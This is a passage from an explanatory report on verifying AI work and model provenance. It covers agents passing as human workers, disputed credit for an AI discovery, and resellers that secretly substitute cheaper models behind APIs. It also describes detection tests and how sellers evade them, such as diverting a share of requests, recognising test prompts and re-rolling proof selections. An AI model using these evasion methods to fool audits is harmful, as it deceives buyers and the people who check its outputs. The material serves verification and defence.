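| An agent does the work | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| A person does the work | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 flagged accounts, or 28%, are mislabelled. If the marketplace suspended all 680, it would punish 490 honest people to catch 190 cheats. Honest accounts are so common that the 5% flagged by mistake outnumber the dishonest accounts flagged correctly, even though those are nearly all the dishonest accounts.

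Reducing false alarms helps most. If the test wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest accounts instead of 5%, it would flag 239 accounts, 79% of them correctly. A small study cannot establish a false alarm rate that low. Kang and colleagues' classifier made no mistakes about 30 people, but a test that wrongly flags 5% of people would also clear all 30 about one time in five.

How often a flag is correct depends on which accounts the marketplace tests. If it tests only accounts that clients have complained about, and half of those are mislabelled, the original test would be correct for 95% of the accounts it flags. A flag can then justify asking for a work record or a short live interview. Someone who uses a screen reader or dictation software may enter text in ways that resemble an agent's, so the marketplace should let people explain before it restricts their accounts.

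### Joint work and the CRISPR-like enzyme

These tests assume that either a person or an agent did the work. The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery, described in the first section, is about how people and an AI divided the work. Anthropic claims that its scientists gave only high-level direction, and Bassi similarly reported that the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own".

Within days, a scientist questioned this. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reported that a team at the University of Copenhagen had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. Hunt identified the scientist as Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who called it "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more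 likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

Training records and access logs could help to establish whether the Copenhagen team's unpublished results reached Anthropic's agents. The similarity of the findings cannot help, because two groups searching DNA databases for unusual enzymes could make the same discovery independently.

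The other question is how much people steered the search. A complete log could confirm that the agents searched without human input, but people wrote the brief beforehand and read the reports afterwards. If the team had tried several briefs first and kept the one that worked best, they would have contributed more than the log of the final run showed. To judge whether "high-level direction" is accurate, an outsider would need the earlier drafts of the brief, any abandoned runs, and the notes on which reports the scientists decided to pursue.

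Anthropic has a commercial interest in crediting Claude, and the Copenhagen researchers have an interest in establishing that they were first. These interests are a good reason to want records that both sides can examine, though they don't make either account false.

### Three kinds of byline in mathematics

Mathematicians face the same problem when they decide whose name goes on a proof. If a model wrote a proof and a mathematician checked it, the byline could name the mathematician, the company that built the model, or the model itself. The mathematician can answer questions and take responsibility for mistakes, and the company can do both as an organisation. Naming the model shows readers where the argument came from. But readers can't tell from any of these bylines whether the mathematician suggested the main idea, corrected a gap or only ran the model.

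A statement of contributions can show whether a person or an AI agent did the work, but it relies on the authors' honesty and memory, and "we used AI" could mean anything from correcting grammar to finding the whole proof. A useful statement would specify who posed the problem, who found the central idea, who wrote the argument and who checked it.

### Human labour sold as AI

Companies sometimes have a reason to hide human work. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app nate, with defrauding investors. The app let customers buy from different online shops with one tap. Saniger had told investors that AI completed the purchases, and the company had raised more than $40 million. According to the indictment, the software completed effectively none of the purchases by itself, and hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines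 entered the orders by hand.

Customers could not easily have discovered this, because they received the same goods whether a person or a program filled in the form. A shop whose site recorded typing and mouse movement might have noticed that people were placing the orders, but the shops had no particular reason to check and didn't know what nate had told its investors.

An investor could have asked nate for a random sample of 100 orders, with the software's record of each step and the times when contractors opened each order. A demonstration would have been less useful, because a company can prepare one purchase carefully or have somebody complete it out of sight. The payroll would also have been informative, because a company that claims to automate nearly everything should be able to explain why it pays hundreds of people to enter orders.

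### What prompts and edits add to the finished text

A finished text contains little evidence of how people and models shared the work. The same paragraph could come from a person, a model given a one-line request, or a model that polished a person's detailed draft. A log records the steps that produced the text. For a post on Moltbook, it would need to show what started the process, what the model received and returned, and what appeared on the site.

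| What the log contains | Who did the work |
|---|---|
| The schedule woke the agent, the model wrote a post, and the site received it unchanged | The agent, under its owner's standing instructions |
| The owner asked for a post about consciousness, and the model wrote it | The owner chose the subject and the agent wrote the text |
| The owner's prompt contained the whole post, and the model repeated it | The owner |
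| A post appeared without any request to a model | A person or an ordinary script |

With this information, a platform would not have to infer prompting from uneven gaps between posts. It could use the log to tell the four kinds of post apart even if they all arrived at the same intervals. The log would also have to include the owner's configuration files, because a standing instruction to write about consciousness every day can influence an agent's posts as much as a new prompt each morning.

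Edits matter for similar reasons. Suppose a model translates a 2,000-word contract and a lawyer changes one word, from "may" to "must". The lawyer wrote only 0.05% of the text, but that change could decide who has to pay for a late delivery. A client who has the draft, the edit and the final version can see what the lawyer did and why it mattered. The client couldn't tell from the finished contract alone that anyone had checked it.

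An operator who keeps the only copy of a log can delete prompts or invent a convincing history afterwards. The marketplace can reduce this risk by receiving each entry as the work happens, or by comparing the operator's log with the model provider's record of requests. Logs can also contain clients' secrets, so a marketplace might ask to see them only for disputed jobs and a small random sample.

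Logs also can't record some work. A translator can generate a text on a phone and type it into a monitored editor. The log would show typing at a human speed, but it might show 2,000 words typed in order with hardly a correction, which would be unusual for someone translating from scratch. A careful cheat could add false starts and pauses. If the client is paying extra for a human translator, a ten-minute conversation about why the translator chose particular terms may reveal more than another week of keystroke logs.

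## Testing from its answers which model is behind an API

Suppose the translation firm's agent does the translating itself, as its clients expect. The firm has told them which model the agent uses, but it rents that model from a reseller through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The reseller receives a contract and returns a translation, and the reply need not show which model wrote it. The reseller can save money by using a different model from the one advertised, or a cheaper version of the advertised model. This is called model substitution.

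One answer rarely shows which model wrote it, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. At each step it gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the software draws one. But over many requests, different models produce different patterns. Let P be the distribution of answers the advertised model gives to a set of prompts, and Q the distribution of the API's answers. The buyer collects samples and tests whether P = Q. A good test has a low false alarm rate and high power, the chance that it flags a dishonest seller.

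### What a seller can change and what a buyer can see

A seller can answer with a smaller or older model. It can keep the model but store its weights less precisely to save memory, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16. It can also add hidden instructions, train the model further, or make any of these changes for only some requests.

Honest sellers also change a model's output. They choose a temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common, and may penalise repetition or add default instructions, often without documenting these choices. A tester who treats every difference as fraud will wrongly accuse many honest sellers.

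The buyer always sees the text. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which reveal small changes to the model that random sampling hides, but a seller can withhold them. Response times and token counts are easy to record, though they also vary with how busy the service is.

### The shadow API audit

A shadow API is a third-party service that resells access to a named model without documenting how it reaches that model. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues looked for such services in the code behind research papers. Of 92 projects from two 2024 conferences, all using a language model API, 21 called at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched for other code that used those services' addresses, and found 17 services in 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed.

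Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested 24 endpoints, eight models at each of three services. In a fingerprint test, the answers from 11 endpoints (45.83%) did not match the advertised model. At two services, the answers sold as GPT-5 looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a separate test on medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own API but only about 37% through each of the three services.

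The three Gemini endpoints nevertheless passed the fingerprint test. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the services may have run the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. All three matched the official answers between 49.57% and 49.65% of the time, so they may have shared a supplier or a setting, but the audit could not establish the cause.

The fingerprint pointed to GLM-4-9B at two services' GPT-5 endpoints, but their accuracy on competition mathematics fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points, much less than one would expect from such a small model. The fingerprint may have been wrong, or the services may have sent only some requests to a substitute.

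For this reason, the researchers report evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model. Lower accuracy or erratic response times show only that a service does not reproduce the official one. Even a match isn't treated as proof of which model ran or of an intention to deceive. The same caution applies to the 45.83% figure. Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and a seller trying to cut costs has no obvious reason to make that swap.

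### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to compare an API with a trusted copy of the model using few requests:

1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts. Collect about ten answers to each from the trusted copy and ten from the API, using the same settings.
2. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, counting the positions where both have the same character.
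3. Find the average similarity between two trusted answers (a), between two API answers (b), and between one of each (c). The distance between the two sets is a + b − 2c.
4. Shuffle all the answers into two random sets and recalculate the distance, several hundred times. Flag the API if its distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

If a, b and c are all 0.30, the distance is zero. If the API's answers resemble one another more closely (b = 0.36) but resemble the trusted answers less closely (c = 0.28), the distance rises to 0.10.

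With about 250 answers from each side and a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models the researchers had altered, such as by lowering their precision. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but its power fell to about 75% for swaps between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1. In the shadow API audit, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tried the test on endpoints whose models they knew. It wrongly flagged 4.67% of cases without a swap and missed 18.67% of swaps.

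Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. They flagged 11. Some of these differed from Meta's published model as much as an entirely different model would, but the test could not show whether the cause was substitution, lower precision or a faulty setting. (Liang co-founded one of the companies tested, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this.)

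### Ranking each answer

A seller that receives the same question ten times may suspect an audit and send those requests to the advertised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore sends each prompt to the API only once. The buyer sends the API 100 ordinary prompts and has a local copy of the advertised model answer each of them 100 times.

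The buyer then uses the local copy to score every answer. At each position, the copy ranks the possible next tokens by likelihood, and an answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. An answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero, and answers with less likely tokens score higher. For each prompt, the buyer calculates the fraction of local answers that score lower than the API's answer. If the API runs the same model, that fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about ten of the 100 prompts should land in each tenth of the range. If 30 land in the top tenth, the API's answers contain more unlikely tokens than the advertised model would be expected to produce.

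Zhu and colleagues measured the test's power, averaged over every share of substituted answers from none to all. Average power was 39 to 64% for 4-bit versions of three models. For 8-bit versions, it was 13% for Llama and about 5%, no better than the false alarm rate, for Gemma and Mistral. Hidden instructions that removed a model's safety limits were much easier to detect, with an average power of at least 86%.

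The two-sample comparison flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial, largely because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. The rank-based test seldom flagged the service even with the space missing.

Both tests compare a batch of answers with a distribution, so neither can confirm where a particular answer came from. *DiFR* (2025) explains that replay checks, which reuse the model's random choices, are meant to do this.

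### Fingerprints from chosen questions

*LLMmap* (2024) introduced the method behind the audit's fingerprints, which a buyer can use to try to identify the model that is answering. The buyer asks questions that different models tend to answer differently. A trained program converts the answers into a list of numbers, compares it with stored lists for known models, and names the model with the closest list.

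Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried LLMmap on six endpoints whose models were known, three that served the model they claimed to and three that didn't. It raised false alarms in 3% of cases and missed 5% of the swaps. Modified models are harder to identify. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tried to trace 22 models to the ones they were derived from, using eight LLMmap questions, and the correct parent ranked first in only five cases. Fingerprints can also miss changes that a buyer may want to detect. Zhu and colleagues point out that fingerprints are designed to survive further training and changes in how a model runs.

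Newer tests examine other behaviour. *KBF* (2026) tests for facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, with experiments on 16 commercial endpoints. *AgentProv* (2026), which is for APIs that agents use, gives the model tasks with a fixed set of options and records which tool it picks. The distance between two models is the sum of the squared differences in how often they pick each option. If the official model searches the web 70% of the time and uses a calculator 30%, while the API does each 50% of the time, the distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Hidden instructions about tools could affect this result, but a missing space can't.

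### How a seller can avoid detection

According to Zhu and colleagues, Cai and colleagues showed in 2025 that a seller can evade these methods by lowering a model's precision, replacing it at random, or recognising benchmark questions and treating them differently. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style failed to detect lower-precision versions. Asking the model what it is did not reliably reveal its size, version or precision.

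*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) notes that Cai and colleagues treated occasional substitution as a reason to fall back on secure hardware. It also cites research in which a weaker model learned to imitate another model's fingerprint. A buyer should therefore use unpublished test prompts that resemble real work. That makes it harder for a seller to give the test special treatment, but it doesn't help against a seller who substitutes models at random.

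### When only some requests go to another model

If a seller diverts a share ε of requests to a substitute whose answers have the distribution R, the buyer receives answers from

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

and the difference from the advertised model is

Q − P = ε(R − P)

If the seller diverts 10% of requests, the difference is a tenth as large as under full substitution. Random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, so the buyer needs about 100 (10²) times as many answers to detect it.

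Suppose the advertised model answers "7" 30% of the time when asked for a random digit, and the substitute does so 50% of the time. The table shows how many requests a test needs to detect the substitute 90% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate.

| Share diverted | How often the API answers "7" | Difference | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 20 points | About 50 |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points | About 190 |
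| 25% | 35% | 5 points | About 750 |
| 10% | 32% | 2 points | About 4,600 |

The increase is much smaller if the substitute sometimes gives an answer that the advertised model almost never gives. Zhang, Zhang and Qin show that if a fraction q of the substitute's answers are telltale in this way, the number of requests that guarantees at most a probability δ of seeing none is

ln(1/δ) / (εq)

If 60% of the substitute model's answers are telltale, a buyer needs 5 requests for at least a 95% chance of seeing one when the seller substitutes every request, and 50 when the seller substitutes only 10% of them. The number of requests needed grows tenfold instead of a hundredfold. But the advertised model must very rarely give telltale answers itself. If it gave one in every 100 answers, a buyer who flagged the API after a single telltale answer in 50 requests would wrongly accuse an honest seller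 39% of the time.

The IRIS test looks for such answers by asking for random numbers and strings. For pairs of commercial models that clearly differed, it needed about 64 requests to pick out a 5% diversion, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and 8 for 40%. These figures measure how well the test ranks honest and dishonest sellers, which is easier than keeping false alarms below a fixed limit. With such a limit, the test detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time using 80 requests, with 1.7% false alarms. That result excludes 54 of the 272 pairs, whose answers were too hard to tell apart.

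IRIS can also estimate the share of requests the seller diverts to another model. If 7% of the API's answers are telltale, compared with 1% for the advertised model and 61% for the substitute, the diverted share is (7 − 1)/(61 − 1), or 10%. But the test also detects harmless differences. It distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open model, which the researchers attribute to differences in precision and low-level software.

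### Allowing for honest settings

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published in October, separate honest settings from partial substitution by using a simple difference between them. A new temperature or default instruction shifts all the answers together, while a substitute adds individual answers that look odd. The test gives each answer a score:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

The sums run over the answer's tokens. For each token, s is its surprise under the advertised model (minus the logarithm of its probability), H is the average surprise expected at that point under the same model, and σ² is the variance of that surprise. A typical answer scores near zero.

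The test first finds the temperature at which the scores in the batch add up to roughly zero, which removes most of the shift caused by honest settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the seller if the count exceeds a limit. The researchers set the limit by running the model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. For long answers from the Qwen model they studied, the limit was 5 in 200. A seller who diverts 10% of 200 requests returns about 20 answers from the substitute model.

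With 200 requests, API-TAIL detected a 10% diversion at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. It wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of batches from any of 26 honest endpoints. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a local processor. When the researchers adjusted the two-sample and rank-based tests to tolerate the same honest settings, neither test ever detected the 10% diversion in the main comparison, which used short answers.

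API-TAIL can still miss a substitute that is closely related to the expected model. With long answers, it detected the replacement of the current Qwen release by the previous one, served by Qwen's developer, at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the requests went to the older model. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, it also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own instructions. The buyer therefore has to decide beforehand which changes are acceptable.

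### Why closed models are harder to test

Zhu and colleagues' test and API-TAIL both need a local copy of the advertised model, which a buyer can get only if the developer has published the weights. For a closed model such as GPT-5, the best available reference is the developer's API. A buyer can use it for a two-sample comparison or a fingerprint, but has to pay for the reference answers. Many customers use shadow APIs because the official service is too expensive or unavailable in their country, so they may have no reference.

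The official answers used as a reference can also change. If a buyer saves official answers in January and a reseller's answers differ from them in March, the reseller may have substituted the model, or the developer may have updated it without announcing it. The buyer should query both services on the same day and compare the new official answers with the old ones. If the official answers have changed, the January answers are no longer a fair standard for the reseller.

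A provider that wants to be checked can make this easier. Some services show a short summary of a model's reasoning alongside its answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose hiding a watermark in these summaries, a pattern that only someone with a secret key can check. Their test, SUMMARK, works as follows:

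1. Before the service opens, a trusted auditor uses a secret key to choose a different set of tokens for each model, about 30% of the vocabulary.
2. The auditor trains a small add-on for each model that makes its summaries use the chosen tokens more often. The provider switches it on only while the model writes summaries.
3. The auditor measures how many chosen tokens genuine summaries contain and sets a limit that produces 1% false alarms.
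4. Later, the auditor counts the chosen tokens in a summary that a customer has received.

If genuine summaries of a certain length contain 100 chosen tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 8, a summary with 64 is 4.5 standard deviations below average.

SUMMARK tests each summary separately, so the evidence in any one reply is just as strong when the provider diverts only a few requests to another model. In tests with four small open models, it detected 97.5% of swaps on general questions and nearly all of them on mathematics and programming. At the rates measured in those tests, it would flag about 2 of 200 summaries from an honest provider and about 21 of 200 from a provider that diverted 10% of requests.

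The test was less reliable when the provider ran the right model at lower precision. For the smallest model, it flagged only 4 to 45% of summaries from an 8-bit version. Rewriting the summaries by translating them reduced average detection of swaps to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate the watermark got 62.9% of its summaries accepted. SUMMARK also checks only the summary, so a provider could have the advertised model write that and a cheaper model write the answer.

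### A testing routine for a buyer

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend four checks: at least 24 fingerprint questions, a two-sample comparison, three sessions on a private benchmark, and a look at who legally runs the service. They advise avoiding an endpoint that fails any of them. Judging by the error rates they measured, about 7.5% of honest sellers would fail at least one of the first two checks if the errors were independent, so a buyer should repeat a failed test before acting on it. The translation firm could proceed as follows:

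1. Buy from the developer or a documented distributor if possible. Otherwise, get the seller to state in writing the model version, its precision, the amount of reasoning, and any added instructions.
2. Collect about 200 prompts that resemble the firm's real work, with confidential details removed, and keep them private.
3. Compare the trusted reference with itself, using two separate batches of answers. If the test flags them as different, fix the test before using it on a seller.
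4. For an open model, run a test that allows for honest settings, such as API-TAIL. For a closed model, run a two-sample comparison against the official API on the same day, and add a fingerprint test to look for a specific substitute.
5. Have the API translate some contracts whose correct translations the firm already knows. This can reveal a loss of quality like that of Gemini-2.5-flash, which a fingerprint may miss.
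6. Repeat a smaller version at irregular times, from the account that handles real work. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate will flag an honest seller two or three times a year, so one flag should lead only to a larger test with new prompts.
7. Save every prompt, answer, date and setting. If the second test also fails, send the seller the results and ask what changed. Stop using the service for important work until the seller can explain the difference and a new test confirms the explanation.

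## Proving which model produced an answer

Tests on text alone can show that an API usually runs the advertised model. But if one of the translation firm's clients loses money over a single contract and asks which model translated it, tests on two hundred other answers can't settle the question. Evidence about one answer has to come from the computation that produced it, and there are three ways to get it. Someone who has the model can run it again and compare the results, a secure chip can sign a report of the software it loaded, or the provider can supply a mathematical proof.

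### Why the same model gives slightly different numbers

The simplest check would be to run the model again and compare the text, but a model often gives different answers to the same input, even when it always picks the most likely token. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which 1,000 such runs of a large Qwen model on one input produced 80 different answers.

The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of products for each value in a model, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many other requests it is handling. The resulting differences are tiny,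 but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer continues from a different word.

A replay check therefore has to tolerate small differences. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's answer through the model together, which gives the model's internal values and predictions at every position in one pass. Because the verifier doesn't generate a new answer, an early difference can't disrupt the rest of the comparison. The pass is also faster than generation because the chip processes all the tokens in parallel. *DiFR* reports that it often handles three to five times as many tokens per second.

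### Comparing internal values

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare the numbers in the model's last hidden layer:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the provider's software picks out the 128 largest values in that layer.
2. It packs their positions and values into a record of 258 bytes, which the provider sends with the answer.
3. The verifier passes the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model and finds the values at the same points.
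4. The verifier rejects the answer if the two sets differ by more than fixed limits.

The method uses the largest values because rounding affects small ones more. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which sets its rough size, and further digits. In 2,000 runs of Llama 3.1 8B, 99.5% of the 128 largest values had the same exponent in both computations, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 values in the layer.

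Ong and colleagues set the limits after measuring how much honest runs differed across GPU types, ways of dividing the work among GPUs, and software versions. In the number format that most services use, a set of 128 values can pass with up to 38 mismatched exponents. Where the exponents match, the remaining digits may differ by a mean of up to 10 steps and a median of up to 8, on a scale of 128 possible settings. None of the honest runs exceeded these limits. In tests on three models, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

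That perfect score may not carry over to subtler changes. *DiFR* reports that TOPLOC's single set of limits for all models fails to detect small deviations, such as storing the weights less precisely. Limits loose enough to pass every honest machine can also pass a slightly altered model. The paper's own version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the internal values by combining them at random instead of keeping only the largest, and sets its threshold from honest runs of the model being checked. With two tokens, it separated a 4-bit model from the original with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered sample scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one.

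A more serious weakness of both methods is that they show the advertised model could have processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could have a cheap model translate the contract, run the advertised model once over the finished translation, and send the internal values from that run. The check would succeed. Processing finished text costs less than generating it, so the provider might even save money.

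### Replaying the random choices

Token-DiFR, the other method in *DiFR*, closes this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. Most software chooses by scoring every possible token, adding a random number to each score, and picking the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting number that always generates the same sequence, so a verifier who knows the seed can repeat the choice.

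Suppose the model gives "must" a score of 5.0 and "shall" a score of 4.6, and the seed adds 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the answer should contain "shall". If the provider returned "must", the verifier records a gap of 0.3. If the totals were 5.500 and 5.499, rounding could reverse them, so a gap of 0.001 would mean little. The verifier caps each gap so that one extreme token can't decide the result, then averages the capped gaps over many tokens.

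More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest providers and verifiers. At 98%, a 300-token answer would contain about six mismatches, so a rule requiring an exact match would reject almost every honest answer of that length. The average gap works much better, and with 300 tokens it separated a 4-bit model from the original with an AUC above 0.999.

To set the threshold, the verifier runs the advertised model on every type of trusted hardware it accepts, then looks for scores outside the range of these honest runs. With false alarms held to 1%, a few thousand tokens from Llama 3.1 8B were enough to detect lower precision, a wrong seed, or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the temperature change was harder to detect because honest results differed more between two types of GPU. Accepting more kinds of hardware makes the check fairer to providers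 but less sensitive to small changes.

The client should choose the seed or agree on it with the provider in advance, because a provider that chose its own seed after seeing the prompt could try several and keep the answer it preferred. If a provider won't share seeds, the client can set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. This works with any open model today, although a dishonest provider might learn to treat such requests as tests.

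Token-DiFR adds no computation for the provider, and the verifier runs the model once over each answer it checks. The verifier needs the weights, the full prompt and a GPU large enough for the model. A buyer of an open model can meet these requirements and check answers without trusting anyone else. With a closed model, only the developer or an auditor it approves can run the check, so the buyer has to trust that party to report the result accurately and often to handle the client's documents.

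For buyers who have access to an open model but no suitable GPU, *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the provider lock in the model's internal values with a short code and later reveal the ones the verifier asks about. On LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and verification took 0.12% as long as the original computation. The scheme relies on someone to generate its public parameters and keep the secret behind them hidden. Its chance of catching a wrong answer depends on which layers the verifier asks about.

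### What a secure chip can sign

Replay is impossible for most buyers of closed models, but a provider can run the model inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected processor that can also hold a rented key. Earlier, a security chip served to recognise a machine. Here its job is to report what the machine is running, in an attestation:

1. The provider starts the protected environment and loads the program that serves the model.
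2. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
3. The buyer checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one published for the approved program.

These steps establish what one server loaded when it started, but not that a particular translation came from that server. A provider could keep one server running the approved program for inspections and send its customers' work to a cheaper one. To link answers to the inspected server, the approved program has to create its own signing key inside the protected environment and include the public half in the attestation. It then signs each answer together with the prompt and a random number from the client. A client who receives a valid signature knows that the attested program returned this answer to this request.

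If the program's hash doesn't cover the model's weights, the operator can load different ones, so the program should check a hash of the weights before it starts. Someone also has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the published hash. Otherwise the buyer may have proof of which program the server ran without knowing that the program forwards half its requests elsewhere.

The buyer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Someone who stole the manufacturer's key or exploited a flaw in the chip's internal software could forge attestations, and attackers can sometimes learn a chip's secrets by measuring its timing or power use. The method also doesn't work on some of the specialised processors that large providers use.

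Secure hardware adds little overhead, however. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 in which throughput fell by 2.9% with 64 requests running at once and by 15.4% with one at a time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers secure hardware promising because it adds much less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof, but notes that it depends on providers adopting it. A buyer can't impose it from outside, as they can a test on the text.

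### What the first proofs cost

With a zero-knowledge proof, no one has to trust a chip maker or hand the weights to a verifier. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the weights that ties the provider to those weights without revealing them. For each answer, the provider then proves that weights matching the commitment produce that answer from that prompt.

Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) were the first to do this for language models with as many as 13 billion parameters, with a system called zkLLM. For the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMa-2, they reported these costs on one A100 GPU:

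| Step | How often | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | Once per model | 986 seconds |
| Prove a computation | For each proof | 803 seconds |
| Check the proof | For each proof | 3.95 seconds |

Later papers have made the system look much slower than it is. Ong and colleagues describe 986 seconds as the time to generate a proof and 803 seconds as the time to validate it. They then multiply both figures by 2,000 tokens to get 23 days of proving and 18 days of checking for one answer. *DiFR* labels the two figures correctly but also multiplies both by 2,000, which gives 23 days for a commitment that the provider makes only once.

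The figure of 18 days is probably also far too high. Sun and colleagues timed a pass over 2,048 tokens, and one pass over a finished text covers every position in it. If a prompt and answer together fit within that length, a single proof of about 13 minutes could in principle cover the model's computation for them, though proving the random choice of each token would add time.

Thirteen minutes is still a long time for one answer, and the early systems had another drawback. They did their arithmetic in whole numbers, so the provider had to run the proof on a converted copy of the model instead of the one it served. The conversion hardly affected quality in zkLLM, but two models of equal quality can still choose different words. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) found that a converted model had the same top choice as the original at about 85% of positions. An honest provider that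 served the original could therefore be unable to prove its own answer.

### Checking a random part of the work

Proving only part of the computation takes less work. Lim and Yong divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks. The provider committed to the values at every boundary between chunks and only then learned which five it had to prove: the first, the last and three others chosen at random. The proof took 1,259 seconds to make and 46 seconds to check. The proof doesn't hide everything about the weights, since this version isn't claimed to be zero-knowledge.

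If a share s of the work is wrong and the verifier checks k randomly chosen pieces, the chance of finding at least one wrong piece is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If a fraction s of the work is wrong and the verifier checks k pieces chosen at random, the chance that it misses the problem is (1 − s)ᵏ. When a tenth of the work is wrong and the verifier checks 30 pieces, that chance is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

| Pieces checked | 1% of the work wrong | 10% wrong | 50% wrong |
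|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 26% | 96% | All but about one case in a billion |
| 300 | 95% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

Checking three random chunks is a reasonable test for a provider that skipped half of the model, but a very poor one for a single bad chunk. The random selection covers 161 chunks, so each check finds the bad one only 1.9% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it would require 160 separate checks of the same fault.

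The formula also assumes that the provider gets only one try. Many proof systems calculate the random selection from a hash of the provider's sealed record, so that the provider and verifier don't have to exchange messages during the proof. A provider can then keep making small changes to the record and recalculating the selection until it misses the faulty pieces. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2, a small model. In the example with 30 pieces, about one attempt in 24 succeeds, so at that speed the provider would need 0.3 seconds on average to defeat a check that should catch it 96% of the time.

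One remedy is to select the pieces to check only after the provider has sealed its record, either by letting the client choose or by using a public source of random numbers. The provider must also be unable to seal several records and choose among them later. The alternative is to check so many pieces that even a very large number of attempts would fail.

### FlashProve-Next

Song's system, released in November 2026, applies random checks to a closed model as the provider actually serves it, without converting it to whole numbers. It works as follows:

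1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, number formats, hidden instructions and rule for choosing tokens, with a proof that the commitment is well formed.
2. The model answers requests normally while additional software records its internal values.
3. When an answer is finished, the provider seals the record.
4. A random selection picks pieces of the computation, with costlier pieces more likely to come up, and some of the token choices.
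5. The provider proves that each selected piece follows from the committed weights within a rounding margin, and that each selected token follows the rule.
6. Anyone with the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof can check the result on an ordinary processor.

The commitment includes hidden instructions and reasoning settings, so a provider can't secretly reduce the reasoning to save money, as the Gemini resellers in the shadow API audit may have done. The client also adds a random number to each request, which stops the provider from reusing an old answer with its old proof.

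The full proof for one answer from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, or 570 seconds with preparation. That is about 103 times as long as the model took to answer. Checking the proof took 10.8 seconds. Song also reports a 10.1-millisecond check, but that figure is for a small demonstration circuit, not a complete answer.

In a test with fewer random checks than the full version uses, the verifier accepted an honest answer and rejected all 13 dishonest ones, including answers produced with 4-bit weights, skipped layers, a shortened context or altered hidden instructions. The system also worked on a 4-billion-parameter model, again with only a few checks. Nobody has yet used it to prove a complete answer from a closed model of 30 billion parameters or more. The original FlashProve, a different system, has handled a model with 400 billion parameters, but it proves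 a whole-number version of the model and makes the architecture public.

### Why it checks 315 pieces

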